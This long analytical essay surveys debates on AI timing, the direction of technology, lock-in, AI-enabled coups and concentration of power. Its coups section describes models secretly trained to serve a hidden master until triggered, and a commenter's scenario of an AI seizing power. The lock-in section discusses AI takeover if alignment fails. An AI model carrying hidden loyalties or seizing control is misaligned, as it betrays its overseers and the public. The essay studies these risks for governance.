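Both he and Andreessen think governance has some power. Andreessen promises that AI can save lives "if we let it", a phrase quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He thinks governments can do great harm by getting in the way, and that the benefits will otherwise come on their own.

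That second belief is the weaker one. A newly discovered drug saves nobody until someone has tested it, manufactured it and paid for it. Effective combinations of HIV drugs existed from 1996, but most Africans who needed them waited many years, until prices fell and donors helped to pay. Andreessen would have good evidence for his view if death rates dropped quickly wherever capable AI was available, regardless of local prices, patents and health systems. If they dropped only where a government or insurer paid for the treatment, faster arrival would save far fewer lives than he supposes, and better rules might save many of the rest.

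### The arithmetic of delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked how a utilitarian who values future people as much as present ones should trade speed against safety. He calculated that a delay of more than 10 million years would be worth it to reduce existential risk by one percentage point (existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential).

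The number is so large because the future could be so long. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that, or 10 million years, whereas a ten-year delay would lose ten years. Safety work that cut the risk by only one part in a million would still justify a delay of about a thousand years.

The answer is very different if we count only people now alive. Lowering the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of 8.2 billion people, or 82 million. About 170,000 people die each day, so 82 million die in about 16 months. If AI would otherwise have ended all death on the day it arrived, a delay longer than this would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If AI would have prevented only half of those deaths, the break-even delay doubles to 32 months.

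Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this second approach in detail. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy whenever

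(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

In practice, people could also wait while researchers made the system safer. The table gives the best waiting times in Bostrom's simplest model, which values all future years of life equally.

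| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

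Waiting is pointless if safety never improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast.

The short waits depend partly on how Bostrom models death. He gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces an average of 40 remaining years. The real figure is about 0.76%, because much of the world's population is young and most of its deaths are decades away. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the loss is also 2 points and the wait is barely worthwhile. At the real death rate, the loss is only 0.6 points. Waiting would then be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 7%, which takes roughly ten years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged,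 so the best wait is somewhat shorter, but still much closer to ten years than to eight months.

The best launch date also depends on how people value future years. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% a year raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, so the best date varies from person to person. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) adds that decision-makers who care only about their own survival have reason to accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity.

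Bostrom does not claim that only people now alive matter, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still counts the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Others point out that living people care about their children's future and humanity's. Bostrom replies that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the far future. That is true, but it doesn't show that voters are indifferent to extinction, which can horrify even those who put pensions ahead of nuclear waste.

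He advises moving quickly towards superintelligence and then being ready to pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In one of his scenarios, where the system is ready now and carries a 20% risk, the best pause lasts about 16 months. Safety tests would make the pause more useful if whoever controls the system is willing to act on the results. A badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes.

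Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so a developer that wanted to wait 16 months would need its competitors to wait too.

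## The view that societies can choose which technologies come, and in what order

Besides racing or waiting, people could build something different, or build the same things in a safer order. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think that societies have a wide choice over what they invent, but that a few powerful people usually make that choice for everyone else. Several researchers who study catastrophic risk claim much less. They accept something like Bostrom's completion conjecture, that most important technologies will come sooner or later, and want to influence which ones come first.

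### *Power and Progress*

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the direction of technology is an economic, social and political choice, usually made by people who have both power and a persuasive vision. MIT's summary of the book starts with medieval Europe, where the nobility spent the new wealth from better farming on cathedrals while peasants stayed close to starvation.

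The cathedrals show who collected the gains from a technology, but the book's bolder claim is about which technologies people invent. Acemoglu and Johnson separate machines that take tasks away from workers from machines that create new tasks for them. Their main example of the second kind is electricity. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans quotes their account of how electrified factories needed welders, machine operators and engineers who kept rearranging production, and how the extra output then needed managers and sales clerks.

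In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, Acemoglu applies the same distinction to the period after the Second World War. Industry automated quickly for three decades, but it also created many new tasks, and unions were strong enough to win a share of the gains. He thinks technology shifted more towards automation after about 1980, just as workers lost bargaining power.

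In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson attribute such turns to power, in which they include the power to persuade. The economics writer Noah Smith complains in his *Book Review* that they define power as the ability to get what one wants. By that definition, if two people want the same loaf, whoever ends up with it had the power to get it, no matter how they got it. Smith is right that a definition this broad explains nothing by itself.

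Comparisons between countries provide better evidence. In countries where workers have more say, companies have made different decisions about automation and still sell successfully abroad, which Gans calls a compelling case against inevitability. German works councils, for instance, discuss new machinery with managers and press for training. This is a good answer to employers who say competition leaves them no choice. It is weaker evidence about invention, because a German factory can decide how to use a robot without affecting which robots anyone designs.

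### How profit steers research

Acemoglu had worked on the direction of invention for decades before the book. In the underlying theory, directed technical change, inventors seek profit, so they pursue the kind of invention that pays best. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identified two main forces. Inventors prefer to improve the production of goods that sell at high prices, and to develop machines that many people will use.

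Suppose an economy has *H* skilled and *L* unskilled workers, who make different goods with different machines. Let *V* be the value of inventing a new machine for one group and *p* the price of the goods that group makes. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, his lecture notes for graduate students, gives the comparison as

*V_H* / *V_L* = (*p_H* / *p_L*)^(1/β) × (*H* / *L*),

where β is labour's share in making the goods. The first term is the price effect and the second is the market size effect.

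The two forces often pull in opposite directions. If the groups start out equal and the number of skilled workers doubles, machines for skilled workers have twice the market, but skilled workers also produce more, so the price of their goods falls. With β at 0.5 and the two kinds of goods fairly easy to substitute for each other, the relative price falls by about 21%. Inventing for skilled workers is then 0.794² × 2, or about 1.26, times as profitable as inventing for unskilled workers. If the goods were poor substitutes, the price might fall by 37% instead. The ratio would then be about 0.79, and inventors would turn to machines for unskilled workers.

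In both cases, rather surprisingly, technology favours the group that has grown. When the goods are poor substitutes, people want them together, so better machines for unskilled workers increase the demand for what skilled workers make. Acemoglu uses this result to explain why nineteenth-century machines so often replaced craftsmen when unskilled labour was becoming plentiful, and why twentieth-century technology favoured the growing number of graduates.

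The model explains the size of the effect less well. In the example with good substitutes, doubling the number of skilled workers at first cuts their relative wage by 37%, and it is still 29% below its starting level after inventors have responded. Their relative wage would end up higher than before only if the elasticity of substitution between the two groups exceeded 2, and most estimates put it between 1.4 and 2. The large rise in graduates' relative pay in the 1980s therefore probably had another cause as well.

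In this model, inventors respond to prices and markets, and a society influences them by changing how many people it educates, what it taxes and what it buys. This supports the claim that people can steer technology, and studies of patents and drugs offer some evidence that research does respond in this way. But no one in the model has a vision for technology, so it gives no particular support to the claim that a small elite has been steering it.

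### A subsidy that can end

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, used the theory to study how long a government would have to push research toward clean technology. Their model has a clean and a dirty technology, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Researchers build on earlier work in their own field, and each inventor profits from a patent for only one period, so nobody earns anything by helping later inventors catch up. If the two technologies are substitutes and the dirty one starts well ahead, all research goes into the dirty one, and its lead grows until the environment collapses.

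A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. While it lasts, only clean technology improves. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, researchers prefer it even without the subsidy, so the government can stop paying.

Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, and whichever one researchers work on improves by 10% a year. If the two are close substitutes (an elasticity of 4, with machines accounting for a third of production costs), the return to clean research relative to dirty is roughly the square of their relative productivity, or a quarter. The subsidy must raise that return fourfold, plus a little more to offset the progress dirty research would make in the first year. The table compares a government that starts the subsidy now with one that waits eight years while dirty technology keeps improving.

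| | Start now | Start in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of clean relative to dirty technology | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Return to clean relative to dirty research, before subsidy | about 0.25 | about 0.05 |
| Increase in return the subsidy must provide | 4.4 times | 20 times |
| Years of subsidy needed | 8 | 16 |

Waiting makes the subsidy much larger and doubles its duration. This puts a figure on the cost of acting late in Collingridge's dilemma, although here the regulator knows from the start which technology is dirty.

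Whether temporary regulation can prevent environmental disaster without ending growth depends on how well clean energy can replace dirty energy. If it is only a moderately good substitute, dirty production keeps growing even after all research has moved to clean technology, so regulation has to be permanent. If the economy needs both, only an end to growth prevents disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues think renewable energy will be a very good substitute provided people can store and transport it. They would still tax carbon to limit present emissions, but a government that used the tax alone to redirect research would have to set it unnecessarily high.

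AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them probably do not fit this pattern. In the model, clean technology can hold a subsidised lead permanently because it can keep improving as fast as dirty technology did. If Barnett and colleagues are right that a tool needing an operator can never match one that doesn't, companies would go back to full automation soon after a subsidy for assistive AI ended. The model also assumes that knowledge mostly stays within its own field, but the same general-purpose AI system can help an accountant or do the accounts alone, so research on either use tends to improve both.

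### Why the market might choose badly

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) argues that research driven by profit goes to the wrong technologies when the gap between private and social returns varies from one technology to another. Companies then do too much research where they can charge the largest mark-up over cost, and too little where many of the benefits go to people who don't pay. He combines findings from several studies with rough estimates of these gaps and concludes that the distortions could be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy, though he calls the evidence "suggestive".

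Automation can profit employers while making the economy worse off when workers earn more than they could produce in other jobs. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year but could produce only $35,000 worth of goods in the next best job. A machine that does the work for $45,000 a year saves the employer $5,000. The worker loses $15,000 by changing jobs, so the economy is $10,000 worse off. Inventors who sell to employers still have an incentive to build the machine.

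Acemoglu and Johnson call automation "so-so" when it barely improves productivity, as with self-checkout kiosks that work badly. This kind of automation is particularly dangerous for workers because a machine that lowers costs by 2% removes a job without lowering prices enough to create many others. Acemoglu and Johnson expected AI to produce a lot of so-so automation, since people are already good at most of what they do and much of their knowledge is hard to write down.

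As a remedy, they would subsidise technologies that raise labour's share of income. The book also recommends stronger unions, public funding for research on tools that extend what workers can do, and reform of the US tax system, so that it no longer taxes wages more heavily than machines and software. They consider a tax on automation impractical for now, because it is hard to tell automation from other uses of digital technology. That seems a serious difficulty for the subsidy too, since officials would have to make much the same distinction.

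Acemoglu still expects AI's benefits to be modest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (*Economic Policy*, 2025), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of the work people do. He made this estimate before AI agents could finish a skilled programmer's day of work, and the 5% figure now looks much too low.

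### The objections of Gans and Smith

Gans accepts that the direction of technology is a choice but disputes the book's forecast for AI. He thinks the forecast assumes that AI will add little output and that employers will ignore what experienced workers know. In 2023 he challenged the first assumption by pointing to programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as half with AI tools. He adds that reorganising work around AI is expensive, so companies will mostly do it where the gain is large.

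He has clearly been right about the technology. But a very capable AI system removes only the worry about so-so automation. If it makes some tasks much cheaper, people will spend the savings on other things, which is good for workers as long as producing those things still requires human labor. Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence concerns a world in which it doesn't, and neither Gans nor the book does much to address that case.

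Gans uses the book's own example of radiologists against the second assumption. In 2016, some AI experts expected machines to replace radiologists within years, but demand for them rose instead. Acemoglu and Johnson take this as proof that AI could not yet match a doctor's judgement, while Gans takes it as a sign that hospitals were not rushing to discard expertise. Smith concludes that nobody can predict what a technology will do to jobs. His reading seems the safest, because it relies only on the fact that the forecast was wrong.

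Smith rejects altogether the idea that societies can steer technology. Acemoglu and Johnson write as though entrepreneurs choose between technologies that automate work and technologies that create new tasks. Smith finds no example in their book of a union or government that pushed a company to develop a different technology for the sake of workers. He suspects that the inventors of the telegraph and the car wanted much the same things as the inventors of the power loom, and he doubts they could have known whether their machines would create more tasks than they removed.

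Smith goes slightly too far when he says that the book contains no engineer who set out to help workers, since it praises Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968 as part of a project to augment human intellect. On unions, though, Acemoglu's best cases partly support Smith. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth interview, Acemoglu describes how the dockworkers' union on the American west coast accepted shipping containers and negotiated a reorganisation of the work that brought more jobs and higher pay. This was a real achievement, but it changed the terms on which the containers were introduced rather than the technology itself.

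Smith also says that economists are no better than engineers at telling harmful technologies from helpful ones. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in 2020 that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the United States. Smith lists later studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and Finland in which companies that adopted robots or other advanced machines employed more people. Some of this evidence is weaker than he thinks, because a company with robots can grow by taking customers from companies without them, so its hiring may rise while total employment falls. But one study on his list found gains across local labour markets in the United States, where this explanation is harder to apply. An official deciding in advance whether to subsidise a new robot would have had little evidence to guide the decision.

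Smith would rather let companies invent what they like and then raise labour's share of the proceeds, for instance through a wage subsidy funded by taxes on income from capital. He notes that if entrepreneurs have some idea of how their inventions will affect jobs, a wage subsidy will also encourage them to invent things that make workers more valuable. That is, in effect, directed technical change. His real objection is to expert panels that pick technologies one by one, and he has the much stronger argument there, because a price change leaves the guessing to people who lose money when they guess wrong.

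His last point, that wages rose and inequality stopped growing in the years when AI first spread, was fair in early 2024, but it is weak evidence about the effects of systems that can do far more.

### Changing the order of arrival

People who worry about catastrophes have the narrower aim of spreading some technologies to limit the harm from others. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that followers of the philosopher Mozi may have been the first to try this, during China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and also taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege.

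Bostrom named the strategy "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, in a passage that *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), reprints. Bostrom argued that someone will probably evade a ban on a profitable technology, and that for something like a self-replicating machine a single evasion could be fatal. He thought people can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He said they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, that meant working on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, while delaying the means of biological warfare for as long as possible.

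Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors, who included Sandberg and Dafoe, turned this into a general principle for research policy in 2022. As Sandberg quotes it, the aim is to use the ways in which one technology reduces the risk from another by changing when each arrives. He sorts the useful technologies by how they do this:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, the United States fitted its nuclear weapons with locks that need a code, although the armed forces resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros.
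- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous one alone and limit the damage, as a vaccine does with a virus.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk. Solar power can replace coal, and safer chemicals have replaced those that destroyed the ozone layer.

The boundary between defensive and safety technologies is loose. Sandberg counts seat belts as defensive because they don't change how a car works, while Dafoe calls them a safety technology.

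Societies can choose the order in which technologies arrive only if more than one order is possible. Sandberg argues that many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, so their order is partly accidental. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long ocean voyages, and thinks the opposite order could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may be centuries older. A defence can therefore exist for a long time without reaching the people who need it, so its date of invention is only part of what matters.

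A simple example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a dangerous biological technique will become available in year 8 and a defence against it in year 12, and that each unprotected year carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 4%. A programme that brings the defence forward to year 9 cuts it to about 1%. But if other funders would have brought the defence forward to year 10 anyway, the programme removes only one percentage point. If its research also makes the dangerous technique available a year earlier, the gap is two years with or without the programme, so the programme does not reduce the risk.

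Sandberg points out that hurrying a good technology is in one respect easier than stopping a bad one. If 20 laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. Likewise, if each of 20 funders has only a 5% chance of seeing a neglected vaccine's value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 64%. Researchers are also much more willing to accept new funding than new restrictions.

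Solar power is his best example of deliberate acceleration. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments have doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Public spending on early panels therefore worked much as Acemoglu and colleagues' temporary subsidy was supposed to.

### Finding two open paths

Dafoe calls differential development a very important idea and thinks the whole field of AI safety rests on it, but he told 80,000 Hours that there are good reasons to doubt how often it can work. Someone has to find two viable paths at a moment when extra effort could change which one prevails. That is hard because identifying even one viable next step in technology could be the basis of an excellent business, and others are probably pursuing it already. They must then predict where each path leads, including all the later inventions that would follow and their indirect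 effects.

The first half of this objection is strongest for technologies that people want to buy. Car buyers might pay for a seat belt, and companies that sell AI assistants need them to behave well. But nobody makes much money from a vaccine against a disease that does not exist yet. When the benefits go to the public at large, or come only in a disaster, a viable path can go untaken for decades because companies can't profit from it. The difficulty then is finding a government or a charity that will pay.

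Predicting a technology's effects is always a problem, but some predictions are much harder than others. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar waves. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to design the stealth bomber. Sandberg takes such failures seriously, but he thinks prediction is more reliable when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, such as the energy released in a nuclear reaction, or when the technology improves in small steps. He also thinks the protective technology should act directly on the problem and build on something that already works.

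His clearest case is encryption. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break most of the codes that protect messages and payments today, so they could design replacements for a precisely described threat. The US standards institute, NIST, published its first finished standards for these replacements in August 2024, before anyone had built a machine that could break the old codes. The order matters because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. The case passes both of Dafoe's tests, but people rarely know so exactly what a defence must do.

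More ambitious proposals fare poorly. Winner doubted the claim that solar power would lead to local democracy, which depends on predicting political effects several steps removed from the technology. Even the narrower question of whether solar could have beaten fossil fuels much earlier is hard to settle. Dafoe suspects that people often exaggerate path dependence, and that the winning technologies usually had lower costs or larger benefits from the start.

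Two public programmes from 2025 show how the tests apply to AI. In August the US defence research agency DARPA finished a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help, and gave the winning team $4 million. Software companies already pay people to find flaws, so the market would probably have produced similar systems soon. The gain is likely to be largest for free software that hospitals and utilities depend on but nobody is paid to maintain. In July the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its grants pass Dafoe's first test only if they pay for work that AI companies would not soon have done anyway.

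### What counts as defence

Advocates often simplify differential development to the rule that people should work on defence before offence. Nielsen supports the general idea but doubts that anyone can apply the rule reliably. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looked purely defensive, would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that can block retaliation has less to fear from striking first. By the same logic, missiles that can survive an attack and hit back may be defensive, because they deter attacks. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or they might give a government a way to control people. Nielsen reports that well-informed people give him opposite answers about such cases, even though they tell him the answer is obvious.

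Bostrom's own list is also now disputed. In 2002 he thought surveillance would reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom also recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help people survive nanotechnology, which many then considered the more pressing danger. Yudkowsky and Soares now want to stop the development of superintelligence.

Nielsen admits that his examples may look like nitpicking, but a funder who misjudges a technology could make the world more dangerous. For existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, he thinks it is usually clear whether they make the world safer. For new ones, he wants independent people to reassess them regularly. In several of his examples, the answer also depends on rules and institutions. A missile shield is less threatening if rivals share it or can inspect it, and even a vaccine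 becomes a weapon if one side withholds it. To that extent, choosing the right order cannot replace governance, because governance partly determines which technologies are safe.

He adds that the strategy quietly shifts power towards people who build technology, because it responds to the dangers of technology with more technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tried to address this problem in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), written soon after Andreessen's manifesto. He proposed "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for most technology but wants people to favour the kinds that make defence easier than attack, without giving control to a central authority. His examples include clean indoor air, early warning of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online.

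A second test for funders is whether a technology keeps power decentralised. Cameras that only the police can view might reduce crime, but they fail the test because they concentrate power. An air filter passes because it protects everyone in the room without giving anyone power over them. The test leaves some cases unclear, such as a program that finds flaws in software, which is as useful to attackers as to the software's owners. If everyone has the program, safety depends on whether owners repair their systems before attackers get in.

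Buterin himself doubts that defence will always be ready in time. In a January 2025 follow-up, he considered what to do if superintelligence came within a few years. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that was not enough, giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Such a pause would need the kind of agreement between governments that decentralised defence was meant to make unnecessary.

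## The view that whoever holds power over the technology decides the long-term outcome

Buterin's distrust of central control matters most if whoever gains control can keep it. Longtermists, who give great weight to how present choices affect people in the distant future, have argued that advanced AI could make such lasting control possible. Some of them think humanity could survive the arrival of AI and still lose most of what the future might have offered, because of who was in charge at the time and what they valued.

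The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in *Better Futures*, a series of essays released by the research organisation Forethought in 2025. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the series written with Fin Moorhouse, he guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average have only 5–10% of the value it could have had. Anyone who accepts a figure like this has as much reason to care about the quality of the future as about survival.

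MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, think the matter is urgent because, if AI can speed up research, a century of technological progress might happen within a few years. People would then have to quickly make many decisions that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, AI-backed autocracies, resources in space and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. They could not leave all of these decisions to wiser AI systems, because some may have to be made before such systems exist.

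Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once established, is very hard to change for a very long time. It would greatly increase the value of raising *p* in the original payoff example. Suppose the payoffs of +10 and −10 cover one century, after which people can revise the rules. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 is then worth 2. If the first set of rules lasts a hundred centuries, the same increase is worth 200.

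### How lock-in would work

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

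The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what the founders would have thought about new cases. An AGI could question the founders at length about hard cases, and the institution could then store exact copies of the AGI in many places. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of seven copies will get that digit wrong about once in 3 million cases.

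The institution would also need staff who stayed loyal. Human officials have their own ambitions, but the institution could train AGI systems to have only its goals. The systems' goals might still drift as they learned about the world, so the institution could regularly reset them, or restart the original version and ask it to rule on a difficult case. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If a line of philosophical argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid it.

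Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building rival armies.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about loyalty, because nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably. Lock-in, however, requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. Systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and developers could use slow, expensive methods, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI to take over rather than ordinary politics to return.

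The points above concern whether lock-in is feasible. One reason given for thinking it will happen is that even a small, constant chance of entering a permanent state adds up. At 1% a century, the cumulative chance reaches 63% after 10,000 years. That is a good reason to expect lock-in eventually, but in this example the chance this century is still only 1%.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives a different reason to expect the long-term outcome to be decided soon. It argues that when AI improves itself faster and faster, a small lead could become a decisive one, and that people in power have usually tried to stay there. Medicine might let them live indefinitely. If AI systems later made up most of the population, those in power could also design them to sincerely approve of the regime. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much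 possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Whether the winner's values would matter

It would not matter who held power over the technology if everyone who might hold it would eventually want the same things. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with a surprising number of their draft readers, who thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

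People with very different moral views now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Technology could expose deeper disagreements. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences would both cure malaria. But with enough power over their own minds, the first might choose permanent bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the second would consider a waste.

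Past moral progress is also a doubtful guide to the future. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries won wars and grew rich, and that economic advantage could vanish once human labour has no value. Much of the progress came from mistreated groups who organised on their own behalf. Farm animals cannot do this, and developers could design digital servants that never complain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add an argument that does not depend on history. If there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, people might find them strange and not act on them, just as many people accept that they should give more to charity but don't. If there are no such facts, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same values. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that people will agree exactly. But exact agreement is necessary only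 if a very narrow range of futures contains most of the value, a claim defended in an earlier essay in the series. If many quite different societies would be nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough.

They place more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar civilisation, and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such bargains require several groups to hold power, and some protection against people who try to get their way by threatening to do things that others find horrible. So even someone with no idea whose values are correct has a reason to oppose the concentration of power, because a small group is less likely to include the people who are right.

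### How a few people could take control

People who seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet coup had tanks in Moscow, but their commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for this cooperation by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

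The simplest way to hold power over AI systems is to build loyalty to a leader into them. A president who replaced officers and civil servants with AI could demand that it follow his or her orders, and the law would restrain the president only if someone had trained the AI to refuse illegal orders.

A model's loyalty can also be hidden. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally until it was in a position to help whoever it secretly served. If an AI company then used that model to build its successors, they could inherit the loyalty, which might eventually reach the systems that an army buys.

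A small group could also have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. If AI did most of a company's research, the company's models might improve so fast that a few executives or officials would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers. Outsiders might not know these models existed.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to let outside experts inspect the models for hidden loyalties. They also want several bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that each body can check the others. On this account, a few people have unusual influence: those who run the leading companies and governments, security staff, auditors, and the officials who write the requirements for military AI. An auditor, for example, could prevent a dictatorship by finding a hidden loyalty that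 nobody else was looking for.

These dangers exist alongside the one that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Such a coup needs AI that does what the plotters want, so progress on alignment could make it easier. But a commenter in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI with force and could not easily ask other people to supervise it. A system with its own aims might use that opportunity to seize power for itself.

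### One project or several

Putting all the most advanced AI in one place seems unwise if a small group might abuse exclusive access to it. Several people have still proposed doing so, mainly to stop developers racing each other.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines a merger of the Western efforts, which would probably need a large role for the US government. A single project would have fewer sites to protect against spies, and Western companies would no longer race each other. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A longer lead might let the West slow down, or it might frighten China into speeding up. In the fuller version of the paper, Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether merging would be good, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it concentrates power.

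*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. It concedes that the plan's final stage would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, but argues that power is already heavily concentrated, and that if the most advanced systems come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the expense alone will leave very few developers.

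Another option is a global project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that one could end the race, spend what its members think appropriate on safety and give more people a say. The paper acknowledges that such a project might need unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any single member state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it.

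Whether merging AI projects makes the world safer depends on how much it lowers the risk of an AI takeover and how much it raises the risk that the project's own leaders seize power. Suppose there are four projects, each with an independent 5% chance of releasing an AI system that takes over. The chance that at least one does so is about 19%. A merger cuts this to 5%, but makes the world safer overall only if it adds less than about a 14% chance that the leaders seize power. Nobody has reliable estimates of either risk, though racing between projects would raise the risk of an AI takeover, and leaders would be more likely to seize power if the merged project's board answered to a single president.

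*AI centralization and the One Ring* is a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, but it acknowledges that separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards. Hadshar and Davidson sensibly recommend working on safeguards that would help under either arrangement. For instance, outside inspection would make a single project less dangerous and might also give developers of several projects the confidence to slow down together.

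### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the future without anyone seizing it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because these systems need people to function. Votes and boycotts also help keep the systems serving people, but this dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

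In the United States, about 60% of national income has long gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their power as customers. Companies might then increasingly serve the owners of AI, or AI systems that buy and sell among themselves.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run offices, which is one reason they built schools and extended the vote. States that live on oil money need their citizens less, so they often pay off the elite and the army and give everyone else little say. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police would need its citizens even less.

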